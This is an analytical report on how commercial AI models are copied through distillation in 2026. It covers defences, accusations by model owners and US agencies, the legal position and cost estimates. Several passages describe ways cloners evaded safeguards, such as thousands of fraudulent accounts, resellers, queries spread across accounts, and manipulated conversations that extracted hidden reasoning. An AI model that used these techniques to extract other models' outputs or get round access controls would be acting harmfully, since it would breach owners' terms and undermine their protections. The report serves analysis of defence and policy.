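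On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling therefore lowers accuracy by five points for honest customers and by about five for an adaptive cloner. Each answer also takes almost three times as long to generate. In the earlier pricing example, a unit sold for 10 and cost 2 to serve. If the serving cost rises in proportion to generation time, the margin of 8 falls to about 4.1 with antidistillation sampling and 6.7 with Product-of-Experts. The owner would bear the extra cost on every sale, even if nobody was copying the model. These are small models doing mathematics, so the exact figures may not carry over to commercial systems. But the experiment favors the owner in one way, because the adaptive student could only reweight answers it already had, while a real cloner could also ask new questions or rewrite the answers.

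A cloner can also keep training the student after distillation. Javaheri and colleagues fine-tuned a very small student on answers altered by antidistillation sampling, then gave it reinforcement learning. They tested three strengths of the sampling, which reduced the teacher's own accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% in relative terms. At the two lower strengths, the students were clearly worse after distillation, but after reinforcement learning they were almost level with an ordinary student and better than a model that had received reinforcement learning without distillation. Only the highest strength did lasting damage to the student, and it also made the teacher nearly useless to customers.

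The same study tested commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that show customers only a summary of their reasoning. After reinforcement learning, student models trained on what the Anthropic and OpenAI interfaces returned did about as well as those trained on the full hidden reasoning. The researchers had no full reasoning from the Google model to compare with. The students had at most 3 billion weights and again did only mathematics.

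The protection these defences give therefore depends on the cloner. A firm that wants to avoid fees and knows only how to fine-tune a small model may end up with a noticeably worse model. A rival developer would probably have used reinforcement learning anyway, so using it to repair the damage adds little to its costs. Javaheri and colleagues think owners would do better to look for suspicious patterns across many related queries, but a cloner can make those patterns hard to find in time by spreading its queries over many accounts.

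## Reports of large-scale copying of deployed models

Laboratory experiments show what a student model can learn from a commercial model's answers, but not how many companies collect such answers or how much they collect. The main evidence on that comes from the commercial models' owners, who can see customers' questions. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all said they had caught outsiders copying their models, and the US government accused six Chinese companies of depending on the practice.

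### What the owners say they found

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign that ran from 22 April to 5 June and used almost 25,000 accounts. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) cites a letter Anthropic sent to two US senators for these figures. The abilities the table lists for Alibaba come from The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

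| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, politically safe versions of sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | multi-step tasks, software tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, software tools |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | software engineering, multi-step tasks |

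Some of the copying went beyond training on a teacher model's answers. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against lists of criteria. In reinforcement learning, such grades can replace the program that checks answers. This helps with tasks like writing, where DeepSeek had found no reliable way to score its own models. Cloners also had Claude write tens of thousands of new reinforcement learning tasks.

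Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Copying can therefore begin within a day of a model's release.

OpenAI has published fewer figures. On 12 February 2026 it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of collecting its models' answers, which it attributed to DeepSeek, according to Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an operation that the company first observed in early July. The operators manipulated conversations with the models to get the step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI hides from customers. They didn't break OpenAI's encryption or enter its databases. OpenAI linked parts of the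 operation to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, pointed out that the company offered no hard evidence for that link.

In November OpenAI said it was closing thousands of linked accounts a week, and sometimes tens of thousands, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. OpenAI had also trained two student models from the same base model, one on a teacher's full reasoning and the other on the summaries and final answers that customers see. The first generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. Javaheri and colleagues had found almost no difference between students trained on full and summarised reasoning, but those students also went through reinforcement learning and worked only on mathematics. Hiding the reasoning probably hinders cloners most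 if they stop after fine-tuning.

In its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group reported one campaign that sent Gemini over 100,000 prompts. The prompts covered many kinds of tasks and seemed designed to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the campaign in real time and protected the full reasoning. It attributed such attempts to companies and researchers around the world but did not name any.

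Most other public accusations concern China. Copying may be more common there, but Anthropic's sales policy also makes Chinese copying easier to recognise as a breach. A Chinese company can't buy Claude openly, so any account it uses is suspect, while a company copying Claude from a country that Anthropic serves can open an ordinary account under its own name.

### What the counts measure

The companies that made these accusations also did the counting, and they describe their methods only in outline. Anthropic says it identified the three developers with "high confidence" from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, observations by other companies. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of the MiniMax traffic fitted that company's published product plans. This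 evidence is fairly specific about who was involved, but it is weaker support for the totals because an outsider can't check which exchanges Anthropic included.

Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges average about 26 per account per day over 45 days, no more than a busy programmer might send. The total therefore depends on Anthropic's judgement about which accounts belonged together and what they were for. An exchange is also a poor unit of measurement, since it may be a one-line reply or a long piece of programming. Nathan Lambert estimates that the 16 million exchanges reported in February amounted to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens.

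The totals could be too high or too low. Resellers mix distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, and Anthropic does not say whether it removed those requests from its figures. Owners also don't see every request to their models. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that when a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share it with the model's developer. A cloner who divides its work among several providers shows each of them only a part, and nobody knows how much copying they have all missed.

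The owners also have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and presents the campaigns as a further reason for them. Its figures may still be accurate, but this interest is a reason for someone else to check them.

### The September advisory and its chronology

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published an advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. They said distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy and has significantly reduced the time and money they need to train a leading model.

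The agencies list twelve models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train its R1 and V3 models "between late 2024 and mid-2025". These dates are inconsistent, as the table shows by listing ten of the twelve alongside DeepSeek's own releases.

| Model | Public release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| *DeepSeek-V3* | December 2024 |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | January 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
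| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", do not exactly match the name of any OpenAI product. Of the ten in the table, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o existed when DeepSeek released R1, and neither had the long reasoning that made R1 notable.

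The agencies may have had later versions in mind. DeepSeek updated R1 in mid-2025, and FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) recounts that some developers then accused it of having used Gemini. DeepSeek also released new versions of V3 later that year. But GPT-5, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period the agencies give, so either the period or the list is wrong. The error doesn't clear DeepSeek of copying, but the list can't explain the success of the original R1, and the error weakens confidence in details that outsiders can't check.

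The list for Moonshot has a different problem because it includes GPT-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download and run. Moonshot would not have needed OpenAI's API or a false account to learn from it.

The agencies also say Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, an accusation the White House had already made in July. Researchers doubted it at the time because Fable 5 had been public only since 1 July (Shopifreaks, 2026), and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Two weeks is far too short to train a model with 2.8 trillion weights from scratch, but it might be enough for a last round of fine-tuning. Moonshot may also have had longer. Freifeld mentions that Anthropic withdrew its latest Mythos and Fable models worldwide after the US government restricted them on 12 June, so some customers apparently had access before then. Given these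 dates, Fable 5 could have contributed to K3's final stages but could not have been its foundation.

### China's reply and the published record

The next day, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the advisory's accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies on this pretext. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, adds that the agencies gave no evidence. The advisory makes many specific assertions but includes none of the records behind them.

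The ministry had responded similarly to the July accusation against Moonshot. It denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a note by the Georgetown University research centre CSET on the ministry's statement. The second claim has some support. Sokhansanj recalls that Elon Musk testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally do this to one another.

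The denial is harder to maintain because Chinese researchers have described such work in their own publications. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.

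This evidence doesn't depend on the owners' detection methods, but it covers only small, openly described projects and doesn't show how much companies copy without disclosing it. Reuters also found that government documents encourage distillation, mainly to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but contain no instruction to distil American models.

### Does effort prove benefit?

CNAS argues that the accused companies are technically capable and compete in one of China's harshest markets, so "it would be a remarkable strategic error" if their campaigns brought no benefit. The three agencies similarly infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy.

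A company that keeps paying for answers presumably expects them to be worth more than they cost, but this sets only a minimum on their expected value. Suppose a developer plans to spend 500 on a new model and can collect a rival's answers for 5. It will do so if it expects to save more than 5, which is 1% of its budget. Someone who sees only the copying campaign can't tell whether the saving is 2% or 50%. Copying may also be worthwhile mainly because competitors do it, in which case each company protects its position without gaining much on the others.

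CNAS offers two further points that suggest distillation matters, though neither shows how much. A researcher at Fudan University has said that Chinese companies need to end their "reliance on shortcuts". China also has few firms that sell training data written by experts, so its developers may be getting such material from American models instead.

Measuring the effect of copying directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data. As CNAS acknowledges, outside analysts have neither the model nor the data, and the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores are also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles, but one would expect this pattern whether developers copied the skills that are easiest to copy or spent their limited computing power on the skills that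 customers pay for.

DeepSeek fits the agencies' claim least well. It accounted for 150,000 exchanges, less than 1% of the total that Anthropic reported in February, yet it makes some of China's strongest models. Sokhansanj suggests that its copying may have been closer to the ordinary industry practice that Musk described. But Anthropic could count only the use of Claude that it had detected, and DeepSeek allegedly used other companies' models too. A small set of examples can also have a large effect, as in the *Light-R1* experiments, and grades for reinforcement learning may be more useful than the same number of answers. The low count therefore doesn't prove that DeepSeek gained little, but it shows that volume is a poor guide to how good a company's models are.

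Chinese programmers who want Claude's help with ordinary work have to get around the same ban, so not all use of a forbidden account is copying. The agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to write and check its own software, and that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. Such uses would give a company a reason to maintain thousands of accounts even if training on Claude's answers were useless. Anthropic says the traffic it counted was unlike normal use in its volume, structure and focus. That partly answers this objection but doesn't show how Anthropic classified the doubtful cases.

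ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly made the opposite choice. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, relays a report that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, in 2023 forbade its researchers to train models on rivals' outputs and accepted slower progress as a result. Anthropic has not accused ByteDance, and the agencies do not include it among their six companies. If the report is right, a capable firm can decide against copying.

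The same case also offers some support for CNAS. Zhang apparently expected the ban to have some downside, and the models of several smaller companies that Anthropic did accuse have since overtaken ByteDance's. There may be other reasons for this, such as better research, and nobody outside ByteDance has verified that its staff obeyed the ban.

### After the owners tightened access

By late 2026, the owners' defences had given a rough indication of how much copying helps developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report of 26 November, says Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had fallen behind. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. This is better evidence of benefit than a count of exchanges, because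 it concerns what happens when a developer loses access. It is still one anonymous account of one model, and it does not estimate how much of the delay the safeguards caused. Z.AI did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November.

The same report also covers limits on computing power, which can be loosely compared with limits on copying. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Z.AI's source said the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. These forecasts come from people with reasons to oppose the rule, but they suggest that a shortage of chips would hold such companies back at least as much as a shortage of answers to copy. That fits the view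 of two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations, who told Reuters that distillation was only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. A US official, however, had told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap with American models has narrowed.

Developers who lost access to one model they were distilling have looked for others to copy. Reuters reported that Moonshot had turned to Google and Meta models, according to Constantin (2026), *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. In early December, The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported that many Chinese developers were also turning to Google's latest models. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of that report, *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4*, Google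 was closing suspicious accounts and preparing further measures.

Contrary to Lambert's doubts, the rush to Gemini suggests that cloners do need the newest closed models, at least for the skills these developers want. It also shows that when one owner successfully defends its model, the copying can move to its competitors.

### What access costs

If a model's owner refuses to serve a company, the company can buy access from a reseller, at a price that includes the reseller's expenses and profit. These expenses include replacing accounts that the owner closes. CNAS found a reseller that lists a "ban cost" beside its ordinary operating expenses.

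The effect on the price is easy to calculate. If the owner charges p per token, opening an account costs a, and an account supplies n tokens before the owner closes it, the reseller's cost per token is

p + a/n

Suppose p is 10 per million tokens, a is 40 and n is 20 million. The reseller then pays 12 per million, including 2 because of bans. If the owner closes accounts twice as fast, n falls to 10 million and the cost rises to 14, an increase of only a sixth. Resellers also serve ordinary programmers and researchers, who share the cost of the bans with the cloners.

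Subscriptions can reduce p. A subscriber pays a fixed monthly fee, so someone who uses the service as heavily as the owner permits may pay much less per token than an API customer. The agencies say Chinese companies save money this way. The owner may then lose money on the answers that help its competitor.

Bans hurt cloners more by delaying them than by raising their costs, because each interruption uses up time in which the copied abilities are still new. OpenAI says it wants cloners to get less material, more slowly and at a higher cost. The agencies also recommend subtly altering replies to suspected cloners, which forces them to spend more on checking their data.

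The last term in the cloner's sum, qL, is the chance of being caught multiplied by the resulting loss. Several companies have already been publicly named, so q is evidently not small for a large campaign. L has been small because a company that could never open a legitimate account loses little when the model's owner closes a false one. An American firm that copied a supplier's model would risk losing a service it relied on, and the supplier could sue it in a court with jurisdiction. For a Chinese developer, L depends mainly on what governments do.

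### The legal position

According to Sokhansanj, American law gives owners no clear right to stop others from training on their models' answers. Copyright protects a model's software, but a cloner who sees only answers never copies the software. The answers generally have no human author, so the owner can't claim copyright in them. Patents are also a poor fit, because training on answers doesn't in itself use a patented method.

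Trade secret law protects information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Anyone with an account can get ordinary answers, so Sokhansanj considers a trade secret claim over them very unlikely to succeed. In July 2026 he said the case would be different if cloners obtained something like the full hidden reasoning, but that there was no evidence of this. OpenAI's September disclosure describes an operation aimed at that material, which OpenAI had taken steps to hide. A trade secret claim over that operation would probably be stronger than one over ordinary answers.

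Breach of contract is easier to establish, since the owners' terms forbid much of this copying. But finding someone to sue is difficult. The account may belong to a reseller who used a false name and operates in a country where an American judgment has little force.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, covers access without authorisation. The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people don't break it merely by using legitimate access for an improper purpose. A customer who violates the terms of service therefore generally doesn't break this law, but someone who returns with false credentials after the owner has shut them out might. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeal court upheld the convictions of people who had used other people's credentials to take protected records from a public website. CNAS thinks obtaining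 access with fraudulent credentials may also be wire fraud.

Cloners thus face their clearest legal risk from how they get access to a model, and much less from training on its outputs. Resellers of access also face legal risk. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI models, though the case concerned fake intimate images, not distillation. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom, which suggests that such judgments are hard to enforce.

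### Sanctions and legislation

Osmonbekov (2026) reported that existing export controls did not cover large-scale distillation when Anthropic asked the government for help in June 2026. The Commerce Department can put a foreign company on its Entity List, which requires American suppliers to get a licence before selling that company controlled goods and technology. But the department does not treat answering questions through an API as supplying a controlled item. According to CNAS, listing a reseller would damage its reputation and require American companies to screen for it, but might not stop them from processing its requests.

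A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American AI models, and promised to help American companies defend themselves. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said the campaigns allow foreign developers to release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said "we have the ability to sanction" foreign developers caught stealing from American companies (Quartz, 2026).

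CNAS wants the president to use emergency powers to bar American companies from providing AI services to named foreign developers. It proposes starting with financial sanctions on resellers and extending them to the developers only if the copying continues. Such sanctions would raise L much more for some companies than for others. Alibaba trades all over the world and could lose a great deal, while a start-up with mostly Chinese customers could lose less.

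Diplomacy has made the threat of sanctions less certain. Freifeld reported in June that the Commerce Department had held off putting DeepSeek on a trade blacklist to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, although a committee of government agencies had judged the company a security risk. When American officials complained about distillation at talks in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. China's commerce ministry has promised countermeasures, so sanctions would also hurt American companies.

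On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish foreign companies that extract American models' abilities. In mid-November Reuters still described distillation as legal, and later that month OpenAI was asking Congress for legislation and tighter export controls.

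## Accounts of cost: copying compared with building from scratch

Apart from the expected penalty, the cloner's costs are ordinary business expenses. Company filings, leaked accounts and published prices are now detailed enough to estimate most of them roughly. Estimates of how much cheaper copying is than building from scratch range from hardly at all to thousands of times, mostly because they differ in what they include.

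### What a new model costs its owner

The cost of a final training run is the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran and the hourly price of renting one. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, Epoch AI estimates that 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Within those ranges, 60,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $350 million.

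That is a small part of what OpenAI spent. Epoch estimates from documents OpenAI showed to investors that the company used about $5 billion of computing for research and development in 2024. The total is approximate because the documents include a forecast for the last quarter and Epoch had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread one item over. The final training runs for the models that came out of this spending together cost about $500 million. The rest went on smaller-scale experiments, generating training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

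The same pattern holds for two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), which had to publish their accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million of research computing and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. These estimates are highly uncertain. A single video model makes up about 40% of MiniMax's final-run total, and excluding all its video models lowers the final-run share of research computing to about 12%. Epoch's separate breakdown of company spending also lists $142 million for MiniMax, but over only nine of the twelve months that Denain and Wu cover. The two periods can't both be right, and if the nine-month period is correct, MiniMax's final-run share was below 22.6%.

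A company that can see what works for the leaders should be able to skip many experiments and put more of its computing into final runs. MiniMax's higher share of computing for final runs fits that idea, and Anthropic accused the company of the largest of the February campaigns. Z.ai's share doesn't fit, although the US agencies accuse it of distillation too. Both companies still spent more on experiments than on final runs, and Epoch AI concludes that learning from the leaders has not removed the cost of experiments for either.

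Programme cost also includes people and data. The table shows Epoch AI's breakdown in millions of dollars.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing to serve customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

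The Anthropic column relies on press reports from before the company had disclosed any accounts, and its total was too low. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) puts the company's 2025 operating expenses at $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure. OpenAI spent about $34 billion that year, including roughly $19 billion on research and development, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026).

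Even those figures are out of date. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Much of this computing serves customers (about half at OpenAI in 2025). Still, the growth means that the ratio of programme cost to copying cost rises every year even if copying becomes no more effective, because the price of a given number of answers doesn't rise with the owner's budget.

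### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known figure in this debate comes from DeepSeek, which in December 2024 put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at $5.576 million. It multiplied 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The hours cover general training, a further stage that taught the model to handle longer texts, and a small amount of post-training. The figure excludes salaries and, as DeepSeek stated in the technical report that gave the figure, earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data.

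For what it covers, the figure is plausible. V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 6 calculations per weight per token, that comes to

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

An H800 performs at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second in Denain and Wu's default number format, so the work would take about 0.92 million chip-hours at full speed. DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million chip-hours implies that the chips ran at about a third of full speed, which is within the 15% to 35% that Denain and Wu assume for this kind of training.

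Their shares also give some idea of the costs the figure leaves out. If V3's final run took between 9.6% and 22.6% of the research computing behind it, that computing would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. This is only an illustration, since experiments often serve several models and DeepSeek has published no accounts against which to check the estimate.

In September 2025, DeepSeek said that R1, the reasoning model it built on V3, cost $294,000 to train, on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The first version of the R1 paper, from January 2025, gave no cost, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*.

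TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* adds that R1 trained for 80 hours on 512 H800s, which comes to about $82,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Most of the other $212,000 went on R1-Zero, an earlier model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone and drew on when it built R1. DeepSeek also disclosed that it had used older Nvidia A100 chips for early experiments with smaller models, and those experiments count towards the programme cost. The $294,000 is therefore the cost of turning one finished model into another, while starting from nothing would have cost about $5.9 million for the final runs alone.

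The NSA, CISA and FBI call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out "the true cost of the data" that DeepSeek allegedly got through distillation. If "true cost" means what DeepSeek paid, the omission is probably small. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o. At that price, a billion tokens would have cost $10,000, and 100 billion $1 million. The agencies don't say how many tokens DeepSeek took.

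The phrase could also mean what American companies had spent to build models that could give those answers. DeepSeek never paid that enormous sum, so it doesn't belong in a statement of DeepSeek's costs. But it matters to anyone who cites the $5.6 million as proof that a strong model is cheap to build without other models to learn from. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek denies that R1 learned from reasoning generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledges that the base model was trained on AI-written text from the web. Nobody can put a price on that text because DeepSeek got it for free.

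### The price of a copying campaign

Neither Anthropic nor the companies it accused have said what the February 2026 campaigns cost. A cost estimate can start from Nathan Lambert's figure of 150 to 400 billion tokens. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. MiniMax and Moonshot together had about 16.4 million exchanges, which gives 164 to 410 billion tokens before rounding.

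At the time, Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and $5 and $25 for the stronger Opus 4.5. If the tokens were all output, the bill was

150,000 million × $15 = $2.25 million

at the lowest and $10 million at the highest. The result depends on several things that Anthropic hasn't disclosed.

| Assumption | 150 billion tokens | 400 billion tokens |
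|---|---|---|
| All output, Sonnet | $2.3 million | $6.0 million |
| All output, Opus | $3.8 million | $10.0 million |
| 80% input and 20% output, Sonnet | $0.8 million | $2.2 million |
| The same, at half price | $0.4 million | $1.1 million |
| All output, plus four times as much input, Opus | $6.8 million | $18.0 million |
| The same, from a reseller who adds 50% | $10.1 million | $27.0 million |

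Accounting for input tokens could raise or lower the bill. If Lambert's range already includes them, the bill is lower, because input is cheaper than output. If the range covers only Claude's answers, the questions add to the bill. They can be long, because in a multi-step task the customer's software resends much of the conversation at every step. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for text that a customer has recently sent. If that discount applied to all the input, the $18 million would fall to about $11 million.

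The half-price row reflects Anthropic's discount for large batches of questions whose answers can wait up to a day. The discount suits a cloner with a long list of separate problems, but is much less useful for multi-step tasks, where each question depends on the previous answer. The 50% markup in the bottom row is a guess, and a reseller who shares flat-rate subscriptions among many customers could instead charge less than the list price.

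Lambert notes that Anthropic didn't say whether the cloners used the API, the chat application or its programming assistant, so some of the accounts may have been subscriptions. Anthropic's individual plans cost $20 to $200 a month. If all 24,000 fraudulent accounts in the February report had been one-month subscriptions, they would have cost between $480,000 and $4.8 million, which is in the same range as the figures in the table.

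The cost could exceed that range for two reasons. An older model, Opus 4.1, cost three times as much as Opus 4.5, and the US agencies list it among the models Moonshot used. Cloners also took more than Anthropic detected. But these estimates would have to be far too low for the true cost to be a major expense for a company like MiniMax, which spent $314 million in nine months. On Lambert's assumption, the campaign that Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba would come to between 290 and 720 billion tokens, which would cost $4 million to $18 million at the same prices if they were all output tokens.

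A useful amount of data can cost far less. The 800,000 examples that DeepSeek generated with R1 came to about 4 billion tokens by one estimate from Epoch AI and 6.4 billion by another, which CNAS cites. An outsider buying that many output tokens from Anthropic would have paid $60,000 to $160,000.

CNAS cites this comparison as evidence that the campaigns were huge, claiming that even a third of the February total exceeds R1's data "by orders of magnitude". If the total were divided equally, each company's share would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 33 times as much as R1's data, depending on the estimate. But the campaigns differed in size, and DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would amount to only 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than R1's own examples contained.

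Not all bought tokens become training data either. According to Interconnects, most distillation uses a model to process and improve existing material, which takes many tokens to produce a few good ones. If a cloner keeps one token in ten, each useful token costs ten times the list price. The developers of Olmo 3 fine-tuned it on about 20 billion tokens, and Lambert, who worked on it, thinks ten times as many would have been reasonable.

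### What the answers don't replace

A cloner pays for a final training run and the experiments that lead up to it, unless it downloads its base model. It also needs good questions to put to the model it is copying, and it has to work out how to use the answers, which Lambert calls a research problem in its own right.

Reinforcement learning is the largest item that cloners can't buy from the owner, because the attempts have to come from the cloner's own model, running on its own computers. Lambert says that generating them accounts for most of the computing in this stage. The method described in *DeepSeek-R1* gives an idea of the quantity. R1-Zero went through 10,400 steps, and each step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, so the model wrote

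10,400 × 32 × 16 ≈ 5.3 million answers

Some of those attempts ran to tens of thousands of tokens. R1 then needed two more rounds of reinforcement learning. It also needed two models to score answers that no program could check. DeepSeek trained one on 66,000 pairs of answers and the other on 106,000 examples labelled as safe or unsafe. A cloner could have the owner's model do some of this scoring, as DeepSeek allegedly did with Claude, but the cloner's own model would still have to make the attempts.

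Salaries are another cost. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn $100,000 to $200,000 a year at DeepSeek, compared with about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic. A team of twenty earning $150,000 each would cost $3 million a year, more than some of the query bills in the table.

### Comparing the totals

The February campaigns copied Claude, so Anthropic's 2025 spending is the natural point of comparison. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing that year. If final runs took a tenth of that, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, they cost about $400 million in total for the year's models. The programme cost is harder to isolate, because Anthropic's published totals don't separate research staff and data from sales and administration. Adding half of the $5.3 billion that Anthropic spent on things other than computing to its research computing gives about $7 billion. The half is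 a guess, but the true figure should be between $4 billion and $10 billion.

The next table compares these sums with four estimates of the cloner's costs. The first two count only the queries, at the lowest and highest prices above. The third is for a small project with a downloaded base model, the cheapest queries, as much reinforcement learning as DeepSeek reported for R1, and twenty researchers for a year. The fourth is for a large project, which combines the most expensive queries with the research computing and staff costs of a company of MiniMax's size, about $250 million a year.

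| What the cloner pays for | Cost | Anthropic's final runs, $400 million | Anthropic's programme, $7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only, low | $0.4 million | 1,000 to 1 | 17,500 to 1 |
| Queries only, high | $27 million | 15 to 1 | 260 to 1 |
| Small project | $4 million | 100 to 1 | 1,750 to 1 |
| Large project | $280 million | 1.4 to 1 | 25 to 1 |

It is therefore easy to claim that copying is a thousand times cheaper, either by counting only cheap queries or by comparing a small project with the owner's whole programme. Such a project depends on a base model that somebody else paid for, and the experiments on language models suggest that it would match the original on a few skills at most. For a company that tries to compete with Claude on all its skills, copying is at best about 25 times cheaper, and the company's model may still be worse.

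Several articles about R1 compared the $294,000 with a 2023 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training its foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. That comparison makes R1 look at least 340 times cheaper. Including the cost of its base model reduces the ratio to about 17. The two sums also come from different years, and the later developer had better chips and could use published methods. None of this difference measures savings from copying, since a company that never queried a rival's model would have had the same advantages.

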